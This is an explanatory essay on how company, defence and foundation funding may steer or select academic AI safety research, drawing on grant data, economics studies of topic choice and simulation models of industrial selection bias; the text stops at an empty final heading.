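# How industry and defence funding shapes academic research on AI safety

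## Who pays for university AI research, and what they pay with

University researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) rely largely on outside funding and increasingly on computers owned by others. Governments pay for much of the research, while charitable foundations, armed forces and the companies that build AI systems pay for some of it. Part of this support goes to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some funders have a clear stake in the findings, since a company that sells a model would prefer to learn that it is safe. Whether the company's money changes what academics study or publish is a separate question that is hard to settle.

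Much of the dispute concerns two branches of safety research. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, and on detecting when they do not. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks applicants for UK government funding a typical alignment question: how to design systems that never attempt dangerous actions. *Evaluation* means testing a model's abilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. One evaluation question is whether a good score on a safety test predicts good behaviour after release. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic science, asked for work of this kind in its 2026 call for proposals and warned applicants against proposing new tests that lack "a credible validity argument". A mathematician can make progress on the alignment question without access to a model, but answering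 the evaluation question requires the model itself, which a company usually owns.

### Four kinds of funder

Companies give to universities to recruit, build goodwill and see ideas early. Some also want outsiders to check the field's methods. Mace AI, for example, pays for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia. Its chief scientist, Greg Frank, says he values university research partly because other people can inspect and verify the methods that come out of it (Mace AI, 2026).

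Defence agencies spend more on AI contracts than on grants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 74% of US federal spending on AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024 to the Department of Defense, but only 2% of spending on AI grants. Much of the contract money never reaches a university, and the largest contractor by value, ECS, is a company. DARPA, the military agency academics are most likely to have heard of, funds speculative technology.

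The grants come mostly from civilian public agencies. In the same Stanford figures, 42% of AI grant money comes from the US health department and 38% from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine. British funders include UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and also funds outside research on their safety.

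Much of the money that philanthropic foundations give came from the technology industry, though the foundations themselves may often be disinterested. The largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth rises and falls with the company's. Funders know that these ties can look like conflicts of interest. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in the AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity, to keep its policy funding free of a financial interest. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

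### What they pay with

A *grant* pays for a project the researcher proposed. The researcher must report to the funder but seldom has to deliver a particular result. Grants still come with conditions. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a scheme that normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. A *contract* buys defined work, and the sponsor can set terms for deliverables and publication. An *unrestricted gift* goes to a laboratory or a professor with no project attached. It gives the donor the least formal control of the three, though the donor can decline to give again.

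A *studentship* pays for a doctoral student. Mace AI's studentship covers the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. A doctorate takes several years, so the student's supervisor may have to think about renewal well before the thesis is done.

*Joint posts* split one person's time between a university and a company. Looser double roles are also common. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on the board of OpenAI. He was also one of a group of professors that Schmidt Sciences funded to work on AI safety, and he advises the UK's main alignment fund, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. These roles don't imply that OpenAI pays for his research, but they do show how few people the field has to fill its committees.

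Some support comes as computing power instead of money. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to AI safety research in Britain, or $50 million a year for five years (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). UK cloud companies will supply the machines. Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are among the beneficiaries, but nobody had said how the laboratories would share the computing power when Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) appeared. Computing power cannot pay a student's rent, and it may cost a supplier much less than the announced sum. It may still be worth more than a grant to a team that needs thousands of hours on advanced chips.

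*Model access* ranges from free credits for a public service to permission to examine an unreleased model. It matters most where no substitute exists. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that work that depends on the most advanced models and on large amounts of computing is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". A researcher who needs a model that only one company can provide depends on that company even without receiving money from it.

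### How much money

The best-known comparison of public and private spending, published by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson in *Science* in 2023, is now dated. US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, and Google had spent the same amount on a single subsidiary, DeepMind, in 2019. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, reports that they also found industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's, and that about 70% of people with AI doctorates took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. The spending comparison is rough, since it mixes years and DeepMind's budget paid for more than papers. But even if it is off by a lot, one laboratory's budget was still on a similar scale to all non-defence US government funding for academic AI research.

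The newest official figures come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual budget report of the programme that coordinates US federal computing research. Subtracting the lines for the defence department (now the Department of War) and DARPA gives the second row.

| US federal AI research and development, $ billion | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
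|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Without the defence department and DARPA | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| NSF, research mainly about AI | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The last column is the president's request, and actual spending tends to be higher. The totals also include work in the government's own laboratories, so comparing them with the $1.5 billion of 2021 does not show that academic funding has doubled.

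The counts also disagree with each other. For 2024, Stanford HAI finds $5.05 billion in AI grants alone, more than the government's total for all types of AI funding. The NSF's share of the Stanford figure would be about $1.9 billion, while NITRD reports roughly $0.8 billion for the NSF, even after adding AI work inside the agency's other computing programmes. The Stanford team counts spending on an award from the moment AI-related activity appears in it, which includes a lot of science that only uses AI. Any single total is probably accurate to within a factor of about two.

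The disagreement hardly matters in a comparison with private investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, while Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024. Companies spend investors' money on chips, buildings and sales staff as well as research, so the ratio is a poor measure of relative research budgets, though it gives a fair indication of who can afford a very large experiment.

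### Who pays for academic safety research

None of these totals separates out safety research. NITRD has no budget line for it, and the NSF's $550 million covers AI research of every kind. Finding a figure for safety means checking each programme separately.

Of these grant programmes, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has the widest set of backers. It opened in July 2025 with a little over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the subjects include learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Economists at Yale and MIT, for instance, are studying how rules and incentives might keep an advanced AI system under control.

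A government body runs the fund, but a good part of the money comes from other sources. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller philanthropic funds, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. Amazon and Anthropic contributed computing at the launch, and DIGIT valued the cloud credits on offer at up to £5 million. Most of the backers have not published what they gave, so outsiders cannot work out industry's total share. The mix of backers also makes it harder to sort papers by funder, because a paper that lists the Alignment Project as a funder has government, corporate and charitable money behind it.

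The project's future is unclear. In February the UK government promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has already run two smaller schemes: a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, and 20 projects on how AI failures could spread through systems such as finance and energy.

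Nvidia's pledge, taken at face value, is bigger than any of this. One year of it is worth more than the entire Alignment Project.

Foundations give the largest sums, but mostly not to universities. Manifund, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects it to donate $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure seems to include other catastrophic risks. Redwood Research, an independent organisation, is receiving more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. Academics can compete for some of the rest. In 2025 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, offered roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, for anything from model credits to starting new research groups. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million in 2026. By 1 November it had published no list of its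 safety-related grants and no way to apply for one.

Schmidt Sciences is smaller and more academic. It made 27 safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, and Manifund expects the total to reach about $20 million in 2026. The foundation's main safety call for 2026 offered up to $5 million or more per project. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* reports $500,000 to three professors for AI safety research and $92,364 to a fourth.

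Schmidt Sciences also joined Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation in a 2026 call for research on the risks of very many AI agents interacting. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists awards of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. Three recent papers inspired the call, according to the Technion's *Schmidt Sciences: Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, and the first of them came from Google DeepMind. A company is therefore helping to pay academics to work on a problem its own researchers framed, which ties university research very directly to the company's agenda. Nobody hid this, and the problem may well deserve the money.

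### What counts as an effect of funding

That path alone does not show that the money changed anything. An *effect of funding* is a difference between what academics studied or published and what they would have studied or published without the support. Nobody can observe what they would have done without it. If a professor would have worked on interacting agents anyway, using money from elsewhere, Google's contribution had no effect on her choice of subject.

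The AI Security Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have an incentive to say that their research meets this condition.

OpenAI says it neither created nor influenced the Alignment Project's selection process, and that its $7.5 million gift simply let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already approved. If that is right, the gift affected only the last few of the 60 projects to make the cut-off, and its effect is the difference between what those teams did with their grants and what they would have done without them. That difference could be close to nothing if the teams had other offers. OpenAI's account leaves open whether anyone chose a proposal with the list of backers in mind.

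Comparing funded papers with unfunded ones can't show whether funding changed what researchers study, because funders choose whom to support. The Alignment Project's reviewers scored proposals for relevance, feasibility and the capability of the team, among other things, so the winners differed from the losers before receiving any money. In an invented example, 400 of 800 teams work on the theory of alignment and the other 400 test commercial products. A fund for theory supports 60 of the theory teams. No team has changed its subject, yet all the funded teams now work on theory, compared with 46% of the unfunded ones (340 of 740). A careless reader could conclude that the money drew people away from testing products. Funding may still shift the field towards theory over time, since the 60 teams can hire students and the others cannot. That would be a real effect on the field, even if no researcher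 chose a different question because of the money.

Public funders' choices can also distort the comparison. NITRD says that US government AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". If agencies deliberately pay for what companies neglect, company-funded and government-funded papers will differ even if companies don't influence the research they fund.

Comparing funded with unfunded papers can also miss a real effect of funding. More than 700 applications to the Alignment Project failed, and the applicants had fitted their plans to the same call as the winners. If some of them went ahead without the grant, the call would have shaped both funded and unfunded papers, making them look alike. Unfunded academics may also build on the same company's models as funded ones, or measure their progress on tests that industry designed.

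A better comparison would be between researchers who were similar before some of them received funding. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so the 41 it shortlisted but did not fund would make a much fairer comparison group than all the rejected proposals. A lottery among equally good applicants would be better still. Failing that, researchers can study what happens when a funding source suddenly appears or disappears, or ask scientists what it would take for them to change topic.

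## Do researchers change topics for money?

A funder *steers* a researcher by causing them to work on a different question from the one they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose an economist who studies auctions sees a call for research on AI safety. If she drops her next auction paper and studies how to reward AI agents for honest reports instead, the funder has steered her. If she writes the auction paper anyway and adds an introduction about AI agents, she has only relabelled it. Relabelling takes little work, and it works equally well whether the funder is a company, a ministry or an army. It can still mislead anyone who measures a topic's growth by counting the papers that mention it in their abstracts.

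Grants are often meant to change what researchers work on. Public agencies issue calls on neglected subjects to attract people who would otherwise study something else, and few people object when this works. Such steering is more worrying when the funder has a stake in which questions go unstudied. How worrying depends on how easily money gets researchers to change topics, and some of the best measurements of that come from medicine.

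### The price of a new direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder of medical research, accepts proposals on almost any health topic in its open competitions. It also sets money aside for topics it chooses, through "requests for applications", such as one for new technologies to study the microbes that live in the human body. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction.

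His reasoning starts with two competitions that cost the same effort to enter. Scientists will crowd into the richer one until the expected award, meaning the size of the grant times the chance of winning it, is equal in both. If one competition stays more lucrative, something must be keeping people out. In Myers's model that something is the cost of moving to the call's topic:

c₁ − c₂ = E[w₁] − E[w₂]

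Here c is the cost of entering a competition and E[w] is the expected award. If a targeted call pays more than an open one, and its applicants have moved further from their old work than the open call's applicants have, comparing the extra money with the extra distance gives an estimate of how much money it takes to get researchers to change direction.

Myers measured distance with an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, like this:

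Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

The term f(j) is how common topic j is in the literature, and λ(j, x) rises with the number of times the topic appears in document x. Two documents therefore score highly when both mention the same rare topics often. For example, two papers on an obscure virus score higher than two papers that both mention mice. Myers scored the text of each call against each scientist's earlier publications, for a total of 20.2 million scientist-call pairs.

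Scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 pairs of a scientist and a funding call. The similarity of their past work to the call mattered much more than the money. In one version of the model, one standard deviation more money drew about 4 extra applications per 10,000 pairs, while one standard deviation more similarity drew about 17. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect of similarity was roughly 100 times as large for scientists in the top percentile of similarity as for those at the 80th percentile.

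The abstract of a 2018 version of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, reproduced in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name, said that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives neither number and refers only to "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The paper's online appendix still gives the fourfold figure, as an increase in expected funding.

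One standard deviation is a small change of topic. The appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine, and one a standard deviation further away would test a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, both also in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the virologist would want about four times the expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. Getting the same person to study something outside vaccines would presumably cost much more.

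Some of the cost of changing topics comes from laboratory equipment, since a single piece often costs more than $100,000. The rest comes from scientists' specialised knowledge and tastes. Myers's method cannot separate these causes, and its estimate may also reflect how unattractive the topics are. NIH staff told him they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which tend to be areas that scientists have avoided. Scientists will want extra money to work on a dull or risky topic even if it is close to their own work, so the method would overestimate the cost of moving to a more distant topic. Congress also influences the calls, and the topics it favours may be more promising than average, which would bias the estimate downwards.

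### What applicants go on to publish

A grant application shows only what a scientist intends to do. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, looked at what scientists published after applying. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave them its records of 21 targeted calls from 2011 to 2018, which drew 1,234 applications and funded 152 of them. Mancuso and Broström compared each call with the titles and abstracts of its applicants' papers, from five years before the call to five years after. They did the same for similar Swedish scientists who had not applied.

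Applicants' research moved slightly towards the funding call's topic, by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants' research did. Unsuccessful applicants moved almost as far as applicants as a whole, and the difference between winners and losers was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Mancuso and Broström suggest that preparing an application can change people's research. Applicants read up on the subject and meet new co-authors, and some who are rejected may pursue the idea anyway, with other funding or on a smaller scale. But scientists may also apply because they are already turning towards a topic. The two groups had similar publication trends before the calls, which is some evidence against this, but earlier papers would not show an intention to change topic. Some of the shift may also be relabelling, because comparing texts cannot distinguish new experiments from new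 vocabulary.

The Alignment Project's call may have worked in the same way. If so, both the winners and the shortlisted applicants it rejected changed direction, and even comparing the two groups would not reveal the change.

Researchers who win targeted grants don't necessarily stay on the funder's topic. Mancuso and Broström note that, in Myers's data, scientists who won targeted NIH grants published close to the call's topic at first but moved away again after a few years.

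### When the money comes from companies

*Scientist's Industry Engagement and the Research Agenda* (Blandinières and Pellens, 2021) analysed a 2011 survey of German professors, using 1,331 responses from the natural sciences, engineering and medicine. About 12% of these professors worked in mathematics or computer science. Industry supplied 9% of the average professor's outside funding, and 22% among those with any industry money. The professors answered questions about why they chose their topics and which funders mattered for new ones.

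| What professors said | Share of all professors | Change for each extra 10 percentage points of industry funding |
|---|---|---|
| They choose topics for their potential for knowledge transfer | 17% | +4.0 points |
| They choose topics to contribute to scientific debate | 85% | −1.7 points |
| Industry is an important funder of their new topics | 16% | +8.3 points |
| The German Science Foundation is an important funder of their new topics | 76% | no significant change |

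The largest number in the table is the least informative, because it reflects professors who already get money from companies saying that companies are a good source of funding. Their greater interest in knowledge transfer, meaning the use of results outside the university, is more informative. Their interest in scientific debate is slightly lower, falling about 4 points from a starting point of 88% for a professor with the typical 22% of industry funding. Most professors who looked for transfer potential also wanted to contribute to debate.

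It is hard to say how much of this is steering, because professors who like practical problems attract companies, and the same pattern could appear even if no company had ever changed a professor's topic. Blandinières and Pellens tried to rule this out with instruments, which are variables that predict a professor's industry funding and affect topic choice only through that funding. They had no natural candidates, so they constructed some from statistical patterns in the survey. They conclude that this kind of selection does not drive their results.

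That seems too confident for the finding about scientific debate. The finding was significant only at the 10% level with the constructed instruments, and scientific debate was the only outcome for which a standard test cast doubt on those instruments. The link with knowledge transfer held up better, but the professors reported their reasons, not their topics, and someone can start to care about practical use while still studying the same enzyme.

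Evidence from plant biology goes against the common fear that company money narrows research. The sociologist James Evans mapped more than 18,000 articles about *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a flowering plant that geneticists use as a standard laboratory organism. He linked articles that shared themes, methods or citations, then compared their funding. The University of Chicago's *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010) reports that government-funded studies clustered around established theoretical hubs, while company-funded studies more often explored new gene combinations, new techniques and previously unexamined biological processes. Evans said that industry pushes scientists "to know less about more".

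He argues that because other scientists decide who gets government grants, applicants have little reason to step outside the theories their reviewers hold. A company wants a profitable discovery and does not much mind whether it fits a theory. He also warned that biology could lose its deep theoretical understanding and its habit of checking results if it relied too much on industry. AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science* describes an earlier version of the study, from 2006, as strongly supporting the claim that industry makes academic scientists more exploratory, and more modestly supporting the claim that government money makes them less so.

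Evans's results fit the German ones fairly well, since in both cases academics with company money pay less attention to what other academics are discussing. It is doubtful that these results carry over to AI. A seed company has no reason to care which theory of plant development is fashionable, but the large AI companies built the models that much of the field now studies, so their money could easily draw academics towards the field's central topics. The comparison of articles also doesn't show whether companies made scientists more adventurous or hired scientists who already were. Such selection can change a field even if nobody in it changes topic.

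### What AI researchers say about themselves

For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023. The academics came from six university networks with "AI" in their description, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to suit industry, and they worried that this stifled promising directions. The same academics also resisted industry's influence by arguing for broader definitions of AI and by presenting their work as closer to industry's interests than it was.

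Other interviewees also described relabelling. One humanities academic said colleagues were "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because a little money had become available there. A computer scientist thought funders risked a sudden rush of people who decide they have been doing AI for the past ten years. Because these terms are so loosely defined, part of any recorded boom in AI ethics or AI safety will be old work under a new name.

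Much of the pressure in these accounts comes from universities and governments. National funders reward research with "impact", which in practice means applied work with partners outside the university. Universities may tie promotion to a researcher's ability to arrange such partnerships, and a research network's own budget can depend on them. One interviewee said that with a free choice of subject "I'd look more like a traditional humanities scholar". Without any company having to ask, this person had pragmatically chosen to build a career the university would recognise and an agenda that someone would fund.

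Insecure academic jobs also give companies some influence over researchers they have never paid. Academics on uncertain contracts told Berman and colleagues that they expected to move between universities and industry, so they saw good relations with companies as essential to their careers. Several interviewees were afraid that companies would lose interest in their work, which is the opposite of what critics of industry usually worry about.

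In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17 to find out why the field does so little research with human subjects, such as experiments on whether people come to rely emotionally on a chatbot. The answers show how money can change a research question without any funder wanting it to, though company funding was not the study's main subject.

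Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3). Career worries rated much lower (0.9). One researcher had a complete proposal for a neuroscience-based study of people using AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. Because of this difference in cost, a researcher who loses a grant may well turn to computational tests of models, which would shift the literature toward questions that can be studied computationally, even if the funder had no view on what researchers should study.

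Supervisors can influence the choice of topic as much as funders. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores and reach human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like an ordinary AI doctorate. A survey of thesis titles would miss this kind of relabelling, which is meant to protect a topic.

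Interviews are good evidence that something happens and of how it happens, so a few credible accounts of rebranding are enough to establish that counts of AI papers include some of it. But interviews are poor evidence of how common rebranding is. Berman and colleagues found some of their interviewees through other interviewees, and the people who volunteered to talk to Bo and colleagues were probably more interested in human research than most of the field. Interviews also cannot establish what somebody would otherwise have studied. The interviewee who described an alternative career as a traditional humanities scholar was guessing. Interviewees may also distort their accounts because they are embarrassed to admit that a sponsor changed their mind, or because they want to blame a sponsor for a dull project.

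### Is steering easier in AI?

Many of the obstacles that make it expensive for a virologist to change topics are weaker in AI. A computer scientist who knows how to train and probe a language model can use the same skills to study deception, racial bias or bad medical advice. Myers's algorithm might rate these topics as distant, yet moving from one to another could take only weeks and require no new equipment. If so, a grant far too small to change what a medical laboratory studies could change what an AI group does next.

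The field also has many newcomers. Researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues had worked on AI safety or ethics for 4.4 years on average. Myers measured how far a topic was from a scientist's past publications, so his estimate doesn't cover students who have none. A sponsor that funds a doctorate on a set subject may influence a student's choice of topic before the student has specialised. A fast-growing field could therefore change direction mainly through the people entering it, even if no professor changed topic.

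The Swedish results give some reason for caution. Mancuso and Broström found it especially striking that junior scientists who won grants showed no extra shift in topic, since one might expect money to influence this group most. But these junior scientists were already leading grant applications, and doctoral students have much less say over what they work on.

Some kinds of AI safety research are harder to redirect than others. Someone who tests chatbots cannot quickly become a learning theorist. A mathematician who works on alignment could probably learn to run an evaluation, but might find it tedious and would need access to a model. Experiments on the largest models depend on computing power, much as a virologist's work depends on laboratory equipment. A team that has built its methods around one company's model, or around a donated allocation of chips, will find it hard to switch to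 work that needs different resources.

If a modest grant can persuade a researcher to take up a company's question, a modest grant from someone else can persuade them to drop it. A foundation or government agency could therefore undo a company's influence for a similar amount, but only if it has the money and spends it on questions the company would rather leave alone.

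## How funding can bias a field without changing anyone's work

Myers found that scientists in medicine demand a lot of money to change topic. A funder can avoid that cost by finding researchers whose work already suits it and paying them to do more. This *selection* increases the favoured researchers' share of the field without changing anyone's work. It is harder to spot than steering because a funded researcher can truthfully say that the money didn't change her methods or results.

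In an invented example, ten laboratories test AI models for a dangerous fault. Five use method A, which finds the fault in 60% of studies, and five use method B, which finds it in 20%. Each runs ten studies. A sponsor then pays the B laboratories enough to triple their output. Years later, 20 new laboratories replace the original ten, and their founders choose between the methods in proportion to the number of studies published with each. The sponsor still triples the output of every laboratory that uses B.

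| | Studies using A | Studies using B | Studies that report a fault | Share that report a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sponsor | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
| After the sponsor triples B's output | 50 | 150 | 60 | 30% |
| After new laboratories replace the old | 50 | 450 | 120 | 24% |

Nobody altered a result, and the number of reported faults rose at every step, but the share of tests that found one fell. One more complete turnover would bring that share down to about 21%, close to the 20% that B finds on its own. Someone collecting examples of faults now has more of them, while someone who wants to know how often tests find faults gets a more reassuring answer. Whether that answer is misleading depends on which method is better, and if A mostly produces false alarms, the sponsor has improved the literature.

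### The heart drugs

The idea comes from *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), in which the philosophers Holman and Bruner based it on a medical disaster. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats could prevent sudden cardiac death. He also warned that the drugs used to suppress them could make the heartbeat worse, and that most patients needed no treatment. The Harvard researchers treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, counted irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks. Counting deaths took years and cost far more.

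Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. The companies convened a conference on how the US drug regulator should judge these drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Even researchers with no company money came to use heartbeat counts as their default method. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

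Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did not corrupt Morganroth, who recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before they funded him. Many company-funded researchers even helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. But selection may not have been the only influence. Other cardiologists could see what had happened to Winkle, and some may have kept their doubts to themselves. Holman and Bruner therefore simulated a community in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement, to test whether selection alone would be enough to bias a field.

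### How the model works

They started from a 2010 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Each simulated researcher can give patients a drug or withhold it. Patients do well with probability p(drug) = 0.45 if they get the drug and p(none) = 0.5 if they don't, so withholding it is better, but the researchers don't know this. Each round has three steps.

1. Every researcher runs E trials of whichever option she currently thinks is better. E varies from person to person, between 50 and 100.
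2. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. In Zollman's version this amounts to keeping a tally. If her starting belief is worth a successes and b failures, and she then sees s successes in n trials, her new estimate of the success rate is (a + s) / (a + b + n).
3. With probability 0.02, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives with random beliefs. The newcomer copies the method of researcher k with probability E(k) / ΣE, which is k's share of all the trials that the remaining researchers run.

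The third step is what Holman and Bruner mean by a merit-based system: productive people train more of the next generation.

The model represents differences in method as differences in success rates. Researcher i has her own probability of recording a success when she gives the drug, pᵢ(drug), drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.45 and variance σ². Her probability of recording a success when she withholds it varies in the same way around 0.5. A researcher who judges success by a drop in irregular heartbeats would have a high pᵢ(drug), because the drug does suppress them. A larger σ² means that methods differ more across the community.

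The company funds researcher i if

pᵢ(drug) > p(drug) + T

With T = 0.03, the drug has to look successful more than 48% of the time, which is a low threshold because it is still below the true success rate without the drug. Funding lets the researcher run F more trials in every round. A typical researcher runs 75 trials, so if F is 100, she runs 175. Her colleagues then give her results more weight, and she is 2.3 times as likely as an unfunded colleague to train the next newcomer.

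Holman and Bruner ran this model with communities of 20. Even without a company, the community became less likely to settle on the better option as methods grew more varied, because some methods happened to favour the drug and newcomers inherited them. Company funding lowered the chances much further, even when F and T were small, and larger sums lowered them more. When everyone used the same method, the company could not manipulate the community because there were no differences in method to select from.

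A simulation like this can show that selection can mislead honest people, but not how often it does. The simulated researchers are also unusually trusting, since they add up one another's numbers without checking what each colleague counted as a success. Real scientists do check, and can discount a method they consider weak, although the cardiologists mostly didn't despite having plenty of chances.

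Some evidence supports the assumption that company money raises output. Holman's *What, Me Worry?* (2021) reviews studies in which academics who work with companies publish more than their colleagues. One of those studies found that the gain reverses once companies are involved in more than 30–40% of an academic's projects, partly because of confidentiality clauses. Company money therefore probably raises output only up to a point.

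### When independent funding makes it worse

Adding a funder with no stake in the drug can make a community less likely to find the better option. This happened in Holman and Bruner's simulations when they added a public agency that supports everyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. Suppose two researchers can each run 60 trials a round on their own. The company likes one researcher's method and pays for 20 more. She now runs 80 and qualifies for the public grant as well, while her equally able colleague gets nothing. By rewarding output, the agency amplifies the effect of the company's choice.

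When the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for, the result reversed, and public funding made the community considerably more reliable. Both researchers then counted as running 60 trials, so neither qualified, and the grants went to people who were productive without the company's help.

Something like the first policy exists in practice. Holman's review cites evidence that academics with moderate ties to industry win public grants more easily, although those with very close ties lose standing among their peers. In AI safety, a team that had built its record using a company's free computing power would have looked more capable to the Alignment Project's reviewers. The reviewers could have set aside the work that relied on this support only if they knew about the support.

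Universities are better placed to apply such a rule, because they know where their own grants come from. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes that universities stop counting industry-supported funding as a sign of good performance. It also recommends that companies give to organisations instead of named researchers, so that no individual gains prestige from the gift.

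### A company that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start how favourable each researcher's method is. No real company knows that, and this knowledge might be why selection is so powerful in the model. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) tested this by making the company learn from experience.

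Their simulation has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds. Scientist i's studies support a true hypothesis, H, with probability pᵢ, which averages 0.55 across the community. The company wants people to reject H. It keeps a score, Q, for funding or not funding each scientist, and updates the score with a standard method from machine learning called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

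Here s is the scientist, a is the decision to fund or not, and r is the reward, which is higher when the study suits the company. The term with s′ and a′ is the best score available at the next step. The factor γ (0.5) sets how much that future score counts, and α sets how strongly new information overrides old. The paper sets α at 1.05, above the usual maximum of 1, but reports that this seems to affect only how fast the model settles. Half the time the company ignores its scores and chooses at random, which keeps it from committing too early to scientists who produced a few convenient results by luck.

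All the scientists see the results of the funded studies and update their belief in H:

belief = 100 × (a + h − 1) / (a + b + n − 2)

Here a and b are the scientist's accumulated evidence for and against H, n is the number of studies funded in that round, and h is how many of them supported H. A scientist accepts H if the result is above 50. Suppose a scientist starts with a = 600 and b = 400, which gives her a belief of 60, and the company has found 50 scientists whose methods support H only 30% of the time. Each round then adds 15 to a and 35 to b. After ten rounds both are 750 and her belief has dropped to 50, so she stops accepting H, even though H is true and all 500 studies were honest.

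The company could change scientists' conclusions just by choosing which studies happened, even without its inside knowledge. When it was the only funder, scientists quickly moved away from H, and when their methods varied enough, it could bring them to the opposite conclusion. It did not need to influence who trained the next generation, since the same 100 scientists keep the same methods throughout. But the model makes selection too easy, because scientists without funding do no research. Academics can run many AI experiments without a company's help, so the effect should be weaker in AI research.

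Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also added to the simulation a funder that chose scientists at random. The company could then pull opinion away from H only if methods were more varied than before. They doubt that a public agency could reliably identify company-funded work in order to ignore it, and suggest exploring a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. The lottery succeeds in the simulation partly because pᵢ is assumed to average 0.55, so a random set of studies will usually point to the truth. If most of a field's methods missed a certain fault, a lottery would mostly fund studies that missed it. Bedessem objects to lotteries on wider epistemological grounds in *Should we fund research randomly?*

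### Distraction

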